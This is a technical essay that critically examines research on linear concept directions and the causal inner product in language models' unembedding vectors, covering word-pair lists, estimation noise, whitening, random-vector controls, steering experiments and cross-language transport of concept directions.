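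| Frequent⇒infrequent | bad, terrible | ChatGPT-4 | 32 |
| English⇒French | April, avril | ChatGPT-4 | 46 |
| Noun⇒plural | album, albums | BATS | 63 |

The 27 lists contain 641 pairs, and the median list has 21. Both words of a pair must be single tokens, which probably explains why the lists for longer derived words such as "acceptable" are short. The pronoun list could not have been much longer even without this requirement, since English has fewer than ten personal pronouns.

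### Leaving one pair out

To check whether a concept has a direction, Park and colleagues leave out one word pair, estimate the direction from the remaining pairs, and project the difference between the two omitted words onto it. If the pair were included, its own difference would help determine the direction, which would guarantee some agreement. They repeat this for every pair and compare the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs.

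For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs align with the concept's direction much better than random pairs do. The exception is thing⇒part, and Park and colleagues conclude that the unembedding vectors do not encode this concept. Seven of the other 26 concepts have fewer pairs than thing⇒part, so the number of pairs does not explain the exception.

Rearranging the formula suggests a reason. A sum of differences is the sum of the second words minus the sum of the first words, so

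γ̃ = (average of the second words) − (average of the first words).

*Frame Representation Hypothesis* writes the concept direction in this form, as a vector for "female" minus a vector for "male". The way the words are paired therefore does not affect the estimate. Pairing "king" with "actress" and "actor" with "queen" gives exactly the same direction as the correct pairs. Pairing is useful only for choosing the two lists, because it makes royalty and acting appear equally often on both sides, so they cancel.

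The estimate reflects whatever the second words share and the first words lack. Colour words share a lot, and so do the names of capital cities. That could be enough for thing⇒colour and country⇒capital to pass, even if the model has no consistent step from a country to its own capital. Seats, roofs and handles share little except being parts of something. One could look for a consistent step by comparing the true pairs with mismatched ones such as "Austria" and "Paris". Both sets have the same average projection onto a fixed direction, but if the step is consistent, the true differences should deviate less from that direction.

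### What a list of pairs leaves open

A list can also yield a clear direction for something other than the intended concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework* points out that "king" and "queen" differ not only in sex but also in first letter, from k to q, and in playing-card rank, with the queen just below the king. No calculation on this pair alone can separate these three differences. Adding "actor" and "actress" helps because they differ in sex but not in first letter or card rank.

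How much of an unintended change remains in the mean difference depends on the fraction of pairs that share it. For example (not from the paper), suppose that every difference contains a sex vector of length 1, and that a fraction f of the differences also contain a perpendicular card-rank vector of length 1. The mean is the sex vector plus f times the rank vector, so its cosine with the rank vector is f/√(1 + f²). This is 0.09 if one pair out of 11 changes the rank, and 0.45 if half the pairs do. Adding more pairs does not reduce the cosine if the fraction stays the same.

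Several of the published word pairs have a second change of this kind. "April" loses its capital letter when it becomes "avril", "terrible" is stronger than "bad" as well as less common, and "bus" is singular while "seats" is plural. In their follow-up paper on hierarchical concepts, Park and colleagues pair "he" with "her" for male⇒female, although the counterpart of "he" is "she". If most pairs in a list shared such a flaw, it would become part of the direction.

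The definition of a concept makes it harder to justify calling these errors in the estimate. Park and colleagues assume that a word reveals the value of each concept, and conclude that "we can specify concepts by specifying their corresponding counterfactual outputs". If the pairs specify the concept, a list full of pairs like "bad" and "terrible" correctly represents a mixture of rarity and intensity, and the name frequent⇒infrequent is misleading. Changing the list then changes the concept, so the new direction is not a better estimate of the original concept's direction.

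One can instead treat a list as a sample of all the pairs that differ only in sex. A list can then be wrong, but people have to decide which pairs belong, and this can't be determined from the model. I think this view is closer to how researchers use the directions.

 When they judge whether sex and language are separable, they think about sex and language in general, not about 11 particular pairs.

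How a researcher interprets the list of word pairs matters most when a test fails. If the directions for two concepts should be perpendicular but are not, the researcher can always say that a list described some other concept and try a different list. Publishing the lists in advance would prevent this, as it would for judgments about separability.

The existing lists allow one check on how much the choice of words matters. French⇒German plus German⇒Spanish should equal French⇒Spanish. If all three lists used the same sets of three words, the unscaled means would satisfy this exactly in any model, even an untrained one. Park and colleagues' lists have 35, 22 and 35 pairs, so they cannot all use the same sets, and the gap between the two sides would show the effect of using different words. The same check works for verbs, where the change from the base form to the "-ing" form plus the change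 from the "-ing" form to the past form should equal the change from the base form to the past form.

### How noise makes concepts look perpendicular

Even a list without shared flaws gives only an approximate direction, because each word has other meanings and associations. The following calculation is not from any of the papers. Suppose the difference for pair i is s + eᵢ, where s is the true concept vector, with length 1, and eᵢ is noise with length r. Suppose also that the noise vectors are perpendicular to s and to one another, which is nearly true of independent random vectors in thousands of dimensions. The mean of n noise vectors then has length r/√n, and the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is about

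1/√(1 + r²/n).

| Noise per pair | 4 pairs (pronoun⇒possessive) | 11 pairs (male⇒female) | 32 pairs (frequent⇒infrequent) | 63 pairs (noun⇒plural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| r = 2 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| r = 4 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

When r = 2, the estimate from four pairs is 45 degrees away from the true direction, and half of the estimate's squared length is noise. With 63 pairs, the angle falls to 14 degrees.

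Researchers can measure r for a given list from the cosine between the differences of two separate pairs, which should be about 1/(1 + r²), or 0.2 for r = 2. The published results suggest that r may often be larger than 2. Whitening gives token vectors an average squared length of d, so in LLaMA-2 the difference between two unrelated tokens has a length of about √(2 × 4,096), or 90. In Park and colleagues' histograms for changes of verb form, the projections of the omitted pairs stay below 30. If a pair has a projection of 20 and r is 2, its two words must be about 45 apart, half the distance between unrelated tokens. It is not obvious that words like "accept" and "accepts" are that close, and a greater distance with the same projection would mean a larger r.

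The leave-one-out check does not measure how accurate the estimated direction is. Whitened differences of random pairs have a standard deviation of only √2 along any fixed direction, so a projection of 10 stands out clearly even if the estimated direction is 45 degrees off.

Noise also changes the measured angles between concepts. If the noise in two lists is independent, the cosine between the two estimates is about the true cosine multiplied by 1/√(1 + r²/n) for each concept. Suppose the true cosine is 0.3 and r is 2. The measured cosine would be 0.28 with lists of 63 and 47 pairs, the lengths for noun⇒plural and verb⇒past form, but 0.16 with lists of four and five pairs. Short lists therefore make concepts look more perpendicular than they are, which favours the prediction that separable concepts are perpendicular. Lists that share words are an exception, because their noise is not independent.

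The standard statistical correction for this starts by splitting a list at random into two halves and estimating a direction from each. If the cosine between the two estimates is h, the cosine between the full list's estimate and the true direction is about √(2h/(1 + h)). For four pairs and r = 2, h is 1/3 and the formula gives 0.71, as in the table. Dividing the measured cosine between two concepts by this value for each concept gives an estimate of the true cosine. The correction only deals with independent noise, so if many pairs in both halves lose a capital letter, h goes up and the lost capital is counted as part of the concept.

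### Estimates that avoid single-token pairs

Later methods replace the list of pairs with other data, and each of them adds choices of its own.

| Method | What it uses instead of single-token pairs | Further choices |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, follow-up paper | Categories with at least 50 single-token words | Origin, estimate of the covariance within a category |
| *Frame Representation Hypothesis* | Sets of synonyms of any length | How to compare words with different numbers of tokens |
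| *Toward a Flexible Framework* | Contrasting prompts | Layer, measure of length |
| *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts* | Facts the model already knows | Prompt, layers, rank of the linear map |
| *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis* | A table of objects and their attributes | Regularisation constant |

For attributes such as being an animal, Park and colleagues use sets of words. In their theory, every animal word has the same positive dot product with the animal vector, and every other word has a dot product of zero. To estimate the vector, they take the mean of the whitened animal words and multiply it by the inverse of those words' covariance matrix. This gives less weight to directions in which the animal words differ more. For example, if the mean is (1, 1) and the variances along the two axes are 4 and 1, the estimate points along (0.25, 1), which is 31 degrees from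 the mean.

Fifty words are too few to give an invertible covariance matrix in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Park and colleagues therefore use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix. They do this after whitening, which makes the full vocabulary's covariance the identity matrix, so the result does not depend on the model's original coordinates. For most noun categories, words left out of the estimate had projections near the predicted value, and random words had projections near zero.

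Sets of words are not balanced the way pairs are. The animal set contains English nouns, while a random token may be a word fragment or come from another language. The animal vector may therefore partly represent being an English noun. This part should mostly cancel in mammal⇒bird, which is the bird vector minus the mammal vector.

*Toward a Flexible Framework* finds a direction for truthfulness using pairs of prompts, because truthfulness is not a property of single words. A pair might be a question with a correct answer and the same question with an incorrect one. The method subtracts the model's hidden states for the two prompts at a chosen layer, scales each difference to length 1, and adds up the scaled differences. The sum gives the maximum-likelihood direction if the scaled differences follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of the bell curve for directions.

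Scaling the differences to the same length before averaging stops long ones from dominating. For the differences (4, 0) and (1, 1), the plain mean is 11 degrees from the first axis and the scaled mean is 22.5 degrees from it. In the experiments, however, the two methods gave similar directions for truthfulness, with six examples, and for utility, with 20 to 1,000 pairs. Measuring length with the covariance instead of the Euclidean formula also had little effect. The paper attributes this to the token vectors of the LLaMA-2 chat models having a similar spread in most directions.

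Prompts can be as ambiguous as words. In the six truthfulness examples, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B wrote the false answers, while the correct ones came from a standard set of examples. The direction could therefore partly reflect how LLaMA's style differs from other writers', and averaging would not remove a difference that all six examples share. For male⇒female, the method used Park and colleagues' word lists as prompts, so any flaws in those lists would also affect the resulting direction.

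Other methods deal with names and words that consist of several tokens. On most models, less than 1% of the entries in Open Multilingual WordNet, a dictionary database, are single tokens. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* represents a longer word as an ordered sequence of token vectors and a concept as an average of such words. The order matters because Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" (half) into the same tokens in reverse. But each vector still represents a fragment, so "ad" contributes the same vector to "admit" as to "adventure".

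Hidden states can reflect a whole name. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts* uses prompts such as "Osaka is part of" to learn a linear map from the model's representation of Osaka to its representation of Japan. The paper then approximately inverts the map and averages the results over places in Japan to get a direction for being in Japan. It uses only facts that the model gets right in a multiple-choice test.

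With Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the correct larger region for 68% of test locations, compared with 41% for directions made by averaging the places' hidden states. When the researchers edited hidden states to change the model's answer, they succeeded in 67% of cases with the learned directions and 42% with the averages. For categories of people, the success rates were 65% and 10%. So the method used to turn examples into a direction can matter a great deal. The edits are the more relevant comparison for the mean of pair differences, because each edit added the vector for the new category and subtracted the old one. But they changed hidden states, so they do not show how well the mean of pair differences works for unembedding vectors.

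*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis* averages hidden states over the tokens and synonyms of each object, then compares objects that have an attribute, such as being able to fly, with objects that lack it. GPT-4o supplied the attributes and the labels for which objects have them. The method therefore depends on GPT-4o's labels instead of a person's choice of which words form a pair.

A direction computed from hidden states also lies outside the space for which Park and colleagues derived their metric. At the final layer, the matching inner product for two such directions u and v is uᵀCov(γ)v, which uses the covariance instead of its inverse. The derivation gives no inner product for earlier layers, because token scores are not dot products with those layers' hidden states.

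## Do the original experiments test the metric?

Park and colleagues used the 27 directions from their word lists to check whether the inverse covariance makes separable concepts perpendicular. Their main result is a heatmap of the inner products between all 351 pairs of directions in LLaMA-2-7B. Every direction has length 1 and the heatmap omits signs, so each entry is the absolute value of a cosine. Most entries are near zero. The larger ones form blocks of related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts and the four language contrasts.

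For LLaMA-2, the same heatmap looks similar with Euclidean cosines. Most separable concepts are also close to perpendicular, which Park and colleagues call surprising. They still prefer the inverse covariance for two reasons. First, frequent⇒infrequent has high Euclidean cosines with many concepts that should be separable from it, and the inverse covariance makes these cosines much smaller. Second, English⇒French has low Euclidean cosines with the other three language contrasts, but its cosines with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish are high under the inverse covariance.

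The improvement for frequent⇒infrequent may occur because whitening reduces the influence of token frequency. Many word pairs go from a more common word to a rarer one, as "actor" and "actress" do, so their averages contain some change in frequency. Token frequency also appears to shape the widest axes of the token cloud, which whitening shrinks most. This is a practical advantage of the inverse covariance, but any inner product that shrinks those axes would share it.

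For Gemma-2B, the two heatmaps differ sharply. The inverse covariance again gives values near zero for separable concepts, but the Euclidean cosines show no sensible pattern. Park and colleagues suggest that Gemma's origin may be meaningful, but that alone cannot explain the Euclidean result, because concept directions do not depend on the origin. Gemma's use of the same vectors for input and output could still contribute if it makes the token vectors spread more unevenly across directions.

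### Why training might favour Euclidean angles in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues guess that initialisation or training gave LLaMA-2's token vectors a similar spread in every direction. The covariance would then be close to a multiple of the identity, and the two inner products would nearly agree.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed explanation. In its simplified model of language, each token has a value of 0 or 1 for every concept, and each text determines the next token's values for some concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is about royalty, but not whether it refers to a man or a woman.

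Suppose two texts differ only in that the first settles the language of the next word and the second leaves it open. If sex and language are unrelated, a well-trained model should give the same log-odds of "queen" against "king" after both texts. Log-odds are dot products, so

(λ₁ − λ₂)ᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = 0,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two context embeddings. This equation holds in every rewriting of the model, because it pairs a context difference with a token difference. It becomes a statement about Euclidean angles only if λ₁ − λ₂ points along the concept direction for language, as computed from token vectors.

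Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to produce this alignment. Gradient descent increases the dot product of two vectors by moving each one towards the other. They prove that the context differences and token differences for a concept become parallel in the limit, but only for a simplified part of the training problem in which the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two kinds of difference ranged from 0.97 to 0.99.

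They also tested LLaMA-2 on translated passages from books. The average difference between the context embeddings of French and Spanish passages aligned better with Park and colleagues' French⇒Spanish direction and related directions than with most others. However, the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

This makes it plausible that Euclidean angles have some meaning in a trained model, even though the training objective does not determine them. It doesn't explain why Gemma is different. The simulations also produced nearly perpendicular directions for concepts that depended on each other, when the space had enough dimensions. So a right angle is weak evidence that two concepts are independent, even in a model built to have meaningful angles.

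### How close to zero are random directions?

Two random directions in d dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√d. This is 0.016 for LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions and 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048. Among 351 pairs of random directions in LLaMA-2, the largest absolute cosine would typically be about 0.05. On a colour scale that goes up to 1, all of these cosines would look like zero.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) shows how strongly such baselines depend on dimension. For 472 concept-model pairs, it compared removing the concept direction from the model's hidden states with removing random directions. Removing the concept direction reduced the separation between the two classes of examples by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by about 1/d, where d is the model's width. Doubling the width therefore doubles the ratio between the two effects, even if the concept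 is represented no more clearly.

Whitening pushes cosines towards this chance level for any words, as the following calculation (not from the papers) shows. Let u and v be the differences of two independently drawn random pairs of tokens, and let Σ be the covariance of the token vectors. For an inner product with matrix M,

average of ⟨u, v⟩² / (average of ⟨u, u⟩)² = tr((MΣ)²) / (tr(MΣ))²,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The right-hand side is never smaller than 1/d, and it equals 1/d only if M is a multiple of Σ⁻¹. By this measure, the inverse covariance makes unrelated word differences more nearly perpendicular than any other inner product does.

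The contrast in Gemma may therefore have little to do with concepts. If one axis of a 2,048-dimensional token cloud has 30% of the variance and the other axes share the rest equally, the Euclidean cosine between random word differences is typically 0.30. Whitening reduces it to 0.022. A heatmap for 27 lists of random word pairs would show the same improvement, so Park and colleagues' comparison needs one as a control.

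The prediction that separable concepts are perpendicular could still have failed, and it arguably did in a few cases, such as capitalisation and English⇒French. But the many values near zero support it only weakly, because almost any set of unrelated directions would give such values, and noise from short word lists makes them even more likely.

### Experiments that repeat the heatmap

Park and colleagues report four further experiments in support of their theory. Some of them compute the same inner products again.

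| Experiment | Quantity computed | Role of the inverse covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of two concepts' readings | γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z | Same number as the heatmap entry |
| Steering between two words | γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹(γ("queen") − γ("king")) | Same inner product, with one word pair in place of a concept direction |
| Predicting the language of a text | γ̄_Wᵀλ(x) | Sets the scale only |
| Most probable words after steering | λ(x)ᵀγ(y) + αγ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ(y) for every token y | Affects the score of every token |

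To check whether separable concepts have uncorrelated readings, Park and colleagues make two scatter plots with one dot per token in LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000. The readings for male⇒female and English⇒French look uncorrelated, while those for two verb concepts, "accept" to "accepts" and "add" to "adding", are correlated.

Each reading in the plots uses the steering vector Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, so the covariance of two readings equals the inner product of their directions. The directions have length 1, so each reading has variance 1 and the correlation also equals the inner product. The plots therefore show two of the 351 heatmap entries in another form. They add a little information about independence, since a curved pattern of dots would show a dependence that correlation doesn't measure.

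For the steering experiment, Park and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 to write texts whose next word should be "king", such as "Long live the", and kept those for which LLaMA-2 ranked "king" first. They added α times a steering vector to the context embedding, increasing α from 0 to 0.4. Steering towards female raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but barely changed the log-odds of "King" against "king". Steering from French to Spanish changed neither much.

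Only the final scoring step runs after this edit, so the log-odds change by α times the inner product shown in the table, whatever the text is. The 15 texts therefore don't count as 15 replications. Park and colleagues acknowledge in their follow-up paper that the change does not depend on the context. *When Language Representations Interact*, which repeats the same sequence of experiments for more languages, describes its additive edits as a diagnostic of "logit-level effects".

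A random steering vector would also leave the log-odds nearly unchanged. A random direction of length 1 changes the log-odds of one random token against another by about √2 when α = 1, or 0.6 when α = 0.4. The horizontal axis of the plots spans about 20, so a change of 0.6 would hardly be visible.

The increase for "queen" is better evidence, but only if "king" and "queen" were not used to compute the direction. They are the paper's standard example of male⇒female, so they were probably among its 11 pairs. If the 11 pairs had instead been unrelated, with mutually perpendicular whitened differences about 90 long, each difference would have a projection of 90/√11, or about 27, onto the normalised average. Steering with α = 0.4 would then raise the log-odds within each pair by about 11, even though the direction had no meaning. Leaving the tested pair out of the average, as Park and colleagues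 do in an earlier check, would avoid this problem.

The follow-up paper gives numbers for a similar experiment with categories in Gemma-2B. Each row of the table gives the mean and standard deviation, over word pairs, of the change in log-odds for one steering vector of length 1.

| Steering direction | Change between its two categories | Contrast that should stay the same | Change in that contrast |
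|---|---|---|---|
| Plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

We would expect a random direction to give results like those in the last column, with a mean near zero and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The result is consistent with the theory, but it does not show that the theory was needed to avoid side effects.

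Park and colleagues tested whether the French⇒Spanish direction predicts the language of a text. They took the dot product of this direction with the context embedding of each of 218 French and 214 Spanish passages from Wikipedia. The products were mostly negative for French passages and positive for Spanish ones, as expected. The male⇒female direction did not separate the two sets.

In this test, the inverse covariance affects only the length of the concept direction. Any other inner product would multiply all the readings by the same positive number, which wouldn't change their signs or how well they separate the languages. The test therefore provides no evidence for the metric.

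It is also a weaker test of concept directions than it seems. Before normalisation, the direction is the average of the pair differences, so

γ̃ᵀλ(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(yᵢ(1) | x) / P(yᵢ(0) | x)].

For French⇒Spanish, this is the log-odds of a Spanish word against its French counterpart, averaged over 35 pairs. Any competent model of both languages should make Spanish words more probable in Spanish texts, so the average should be positive even if the 35 differences point in quite different directions.

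The tables of the five most probable words after steering provide more independent evidence, because they depend on all 32,000 tokens. For the prompt "Long live the", the top word changes from "king" to "Queen" at α = 0.1 and to "queen" at 0.2. For "The prince matured and eventually became the", "queen" comes first from 0.3 onwards. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word at 0.3 is "woman", followed by "queen". A meaningless direction could raise "queen" against "king" if that pair was in its list, but it would be unlikely to also bring "lady", "her" and "female" to the top.

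This supports the claim that the direction represents sex. It doesn't favour the inverse covariance over other inner products, because Park and colleagues show no tables for steering with the Euclidean vector γ̄. That vector would also raise the log-odds along the concept direction, since γ̄ᵀγ̄ is positive.

Mathematically, we should expect the inverse covariance to have milder side effects. Among all steering vectors v that produce the same change along γ̄, the multiple of Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ has the smallest vᵀCov(γ)v, which is the variance of the score changes across the vocabulary. But this holds for any direction γ̄, even a random one, and doesn't rely on separable concepts. A useful comparison would scale both steering vectors to raise the score of "queen" relative to "king" by the same amount, then count how many unrelated words enter the top five.

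### Random categories and untrained vectors

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the critique on LessWrong, tested random words as well as emotion words. The critics asked ChatGPT for five lists of unrelated words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". They then ran Park and colleagues' code on these lists as if they were categories, using whitened Gemma-2B vectors. The plots showed the same right angles as those for animals. Like the animal categories, the random categories formed the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of a triangle.

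The critics' later work, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, also reports similar results from random data. One control replaced Gemma's token vectors with untrained ones and still produced right angles and simplices. They conclude in the abstract that the original results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". These experiments do not depend on their mistaken claim about which rules count as causal inner products.

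The controls show that such plots cannot distinguish a real category from an arbitrary one. The geometry of trained and random vectors could still differ in ways the plots do not reveal. Park and colleagues looked for such a difference in the published version of the follow-up paper, using its noun categories from WordNet.

First, they repeated the test on words left out of a category's estimate, but with Gemma's vectors randomly reassigned to tokens. The words' projections, which had been near the predicted value, fell to nearly zero. This is strong evidence that words in a category share something that neither high dimension nor whitening can produce.

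Park and colleagues also tested a prediction from their theory of hierarchies. If p is the vector for a parent category, such as animals, and c is the vector for a child category, such as mammals, then p should be perpendicular to c − p. The choice of control matters a great deal in this test. The table gives the cosines expected if token vectors had no meaning. These values are for token vectors that are perpendicular and equally long, with plain averages in place of Park and colleagues' estimator.

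| Comparison | Expected cosine between p and c − p |
|---|---|
| True parent, with all the child's words also in the parent's list | 0 |
| Unrelated category of the same size in place of the parent | −0.71 |
| True parent twice as large as the child, each estimated from its own random 70% of words | −0.24 |

The zero in the first row follows from arithmetic alone. If the parent has n words and the child m of them, the dot product of the two averages is m/(nm) = 1/n. The squared length of the parent's average is also 1/n, so p is perpendicular to c − p for any nested lists. Park and colleagues observed this in their shuffled data, where the vectors were still perpendicular although the meaning was gone.

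They also replaced the true parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from zero. They take this as a sign that the right angle is not a by-product of high dimension. But perpendicular vectors without meaning would also give a value far from zero, as the second row shows, because c − p then contains −p in full. This control mainly detects that a child shares words with its true parent.

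The third comparison is the useful one. When Park and colleagues sampled 70% of the words separately for each category, the right angle remained with Gemma's real vectors but not with shuffled ones. They describe a cosine of −0.2 as highly nontrivial in a space of this size, but the calculation gives a similar value for vectors without meaning. Separate samples produce nearly the same parent vector only if the words have a common component. Gemma's vectors pass this test, so the critics are too dismissive.

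A hierarchical pattern in the vectors is evidence for structure in the vocabulary rather than for the inverse covariance. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* found this pattern in Gemma's vectors both with and without whitening. It also reproduced the near-right angles between parents and child differences in a model built only from how often words occur near each other, assuming that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often.

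*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* gives some separate support for whitening. It reports training a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into a few active features, on a model's unembedding matrix. Without whitening, the features had no coherent meaning. This suggests that whitening helps reveal structure, although the judgement of coherence rests on examples. The experiment does not test whether separable concepts are perpendicular.

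### Are the blocks of related concepts real?

Since right angles are so common, the larger entries in the heatmap may be more informative. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost never have a cosine as large as 0.3. But two directions computed from lists that share words are not independent, so their cosine can be large even if the token vectors are random.

Take the changes from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accept" to "accepting". Both differences contain −γ("accept"). If the three token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the two differences have a dot product of 1 and lengths of √2 (in units of the token length), so their cosine is 0.5. Averaging over many verbs doesn't reduce it if both lists use the same verbs. In general, if lists of n₁ and n₂ pairs have k words in common on the same side, random vectors give a cosine of

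k / (2√(n₁n₂)).

When the common words are on opposite sides, the sign is negative, but the heatmap ignores signs.

| Two concepts | Numbers of pairs | Largest cosine from shared words alone |
|---|---|---|
| Verb⇒third person, verb⇒"-ing" form | 32, 31 | 0.49 |
| English⇒French, French⇒Spanish | 46, 35 | 0.44 |
| Adjective⇒comparative, adjective⇒superlative | 19, 9 | 0.34 |

The published examples show that at least some lists share words. "Accept" is the first word of the example pair for three verb concepts, and "bad" is the first word for the comparative, the superlative and frequent⇒infrequent.

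The first six verb concepts are the six contrasts between four forms: "add", "adds", "adding" and "added". Of the 15 pairs of these concepts, 12 share a form. Shared words would be enough to create a bright block with dark cells for the other three pairs. The language contrasts follow the same rule. Park and colleagues point out that English⇒French has a high inner product with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish but is nearly perpendicular to German⇒Spanish, "which does not share French".

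The heatmap cannot distinguish a real effect from the effect of shared words. If French words have a common component, every contrast that involves French contains it, even if no word appears in two lists.

Shared words may be only part of the explanation. Their effect comes from noise in the estimated directions, which averaging over pairs reduces. If each of 32 pairs has noise four times as long as the true concept vector, noise makes up a third of the estimate's squared length, and fully shared words on one side add at most 0.17 to the cosine rather than 0.5. If the noise is twice as long, they add less than 0.06.

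In the Euclidean heatmap for LLaMA-2, English⇒French has low cosines with the other language contrasts, even though the word lists, and therefore the shared words, are the same. Shared French words could still explain the high values under the inverse covariance if their vectors are relatively short in Euclidean length and whitening makes them longer. Comparing the lengths of the token vectors under both inner products would test this.

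Using disjoint word lists would be a more direct test. One could compute the change from "add" to "adds" from half of the verbs and the change from "add" to "adding" from the other half, then repeat this for many random splits. For the languages, no French word should appear in more than one list. If a cosine drops to about 0.016, the shared words caused the original high value. If it stays high after a correction for the shorter lists, the concepts have a common component.

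The follow-up paper comes close to this test with its sibling categories, such as mammals and birds, which have few words in common. Their vectors had substantial cosines in Gemma-2B, and nearly all of these vanished when the token vectors were randomly reassigned. Parent and child categories stayed similar because their word lists still overlapped. The similarity between mammals and birds therefore does not come from shared words, though some of it may arise because both lists are English nouns. The 27 concepts from the first paper still need the same check.

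## Does the metric beat controls in later tests?

Acharya and colleagues tested whether the metric helps transfer concept directions from one language to another, a task outside the original experiments. Their control separates the effect of the token cloud's shape from the effect of its orientation.

### Carrying a concept between languages

Suppose male⇒female has one direction computed from English words and another computed from French words. If the model represents the concept similarly in both languages, a rotation should turn the English direction into the French one. The standard method, Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation that brings a set of source-language vectors closest to their target-language counterparts. Acharya and colleagues expected whitening to improve this by first removing differences in how each language's tokens spread out. Their formula is

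v_transported = Σ_target^(1/2) Qᵀ Σ_source^(−1/2) v_source,

where the two Σ matrices are the covariances of each language's token vectors and Q is the rotation between the whitened spaces. The score is the cosine between the transported direction and the one computed directly in the target language.

The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the perpendicular axes of the token cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one axis. The control keeps the eigenvalues but replaces the eigenvectors with random perpendicular axes. If the orientation of the token cloud matters, the real covariance should do better than the control. Acharya and colleagues compared the two in 17 models and four language pairs, using five random seeds.

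| Covariance | Win rate over plain alignment | Average change in cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 50.3% | +0.0009 |
| Fake | 51.0% | +0.0010 |

The difference between the real and fake covariances is well within chance (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening appears to come from damping high-variance directions, whatever those directions mean. But with a win rate of 50%, there is almost no benefit to explain. Moreover, the fake covariance damps random directions, not the ones in which the tokens vary most. If there was a small benefit, the control suggests that it came from rescaling some directions more than others, regardless of which ones.

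Whitening may also have been too weak to have any effect. Acharya and colleagues add τ = 0.1 to every eigenvalue before whitening. If the coordinates of the token vectors have a standard deviation of 0.02, a common starting value for a language model's weights, the average eigenvalue is about 0.0004. Adding 0.1 then makes the covariance nearly a multiple of the identity, and both versions reduce to plain alignment. The reported t-value of −0.063 is consistent with this, since it implies that the real and fake scores typically differed by less than 0.03 for a given model and language pair. Repeating the test with τ set to a small fraction of each model's average eigenvalue would show whether this is the explanation.

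The formula also uses the wrong power of Σ for this study's concept directions. It multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), which is correct for whitening token vectors, but these directions are differences between final-layer hidden states, which are context embeddings and need Σ^(1/2). The formula therefore shrinks directions it should stretch, and vice versa.

The covariances also differ from Park and colleagues' in being uncentred and covering only one language's tokens. Acharya and colleagues select these tokens by script, which cannot separate English from French.

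The failed transfer is evidence against the hypothesis that whitening by the token covariance aligns different languages' concept directions. It doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, who claimed that separable concepts are perpendicular under their metric, not that the metric would help transfer concepts between languages.

The same control would be less useful for testing perpendicularity. Suppose a token cloud has variances of 4 and 1 along its two axes. Whitening with the real covariance makes both variances 1. A fake covariance with the axes swapped divides the first variance by 1 and the second by 4, which leaves 4 and 0.25, so the cloud becomes more uneven. Unrelated word differences have larger cosines in an uneven cloud, so the real covariance would beat the fake one even on random words.

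### Directions from hidden states and from word vectors

Acharya and colleagues noticed that concept directions from hidden states lie mostly along the low-variance axes of the token cloud. They added axes in order from highest to lowest variance until they had covered half of a direction's squared length. The axes needed held 92.6% of the total variance on average for concept directions, compared with 75.8% for random directions.

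Directions computed from the unembedding vectors showed the opposite pattern. The table gives the Gini deviation for four models. Negative values again mean the directions lean towards the low-variance axes.

| Model | Concepts, from hidden states | Concepts, from word vectors | Random word-vector differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.356 | +0.046 | −0.095 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.140 | +0.103 | −0.124 |
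| Gemma-2-2B | −0.389 | +0.073 | −0.117 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.436 | +0.056 | −0.071 |

The hidden-state result varies more across models than the paper suggests. The paper emphasizes that the score is negative in all 17 models, but random directions also score negative, between −0.16 and −0.21 in the Qwen models. On the half-length measure, concept directions lean towards low variance more than random directions do in 14 models, equally in Llama-3.2-3B, and less in Llama-3.2-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B.

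Acharya and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoder features and the weights of linear probes, which are classifiers trained to recognise a concept, to check that subtracting hidden states had not created the pattern. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probes score −0.185, almost the same as random directions at −0.175. Probe weights also differ in kind from hidden-state differences. Like token differences, they are used to detect a concept in a hidden state, so they should not count as another estimate of the same direction.

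The word-vector result has a clearer baseline, but its random pairs come from the whole vocabulary, including rare tokens and fragments, while the concept lists contain mostly common whole words. Token frequency appears to shape the widest axes, so random pairs of words as common as those in the concept lists would be a fairer comparison.

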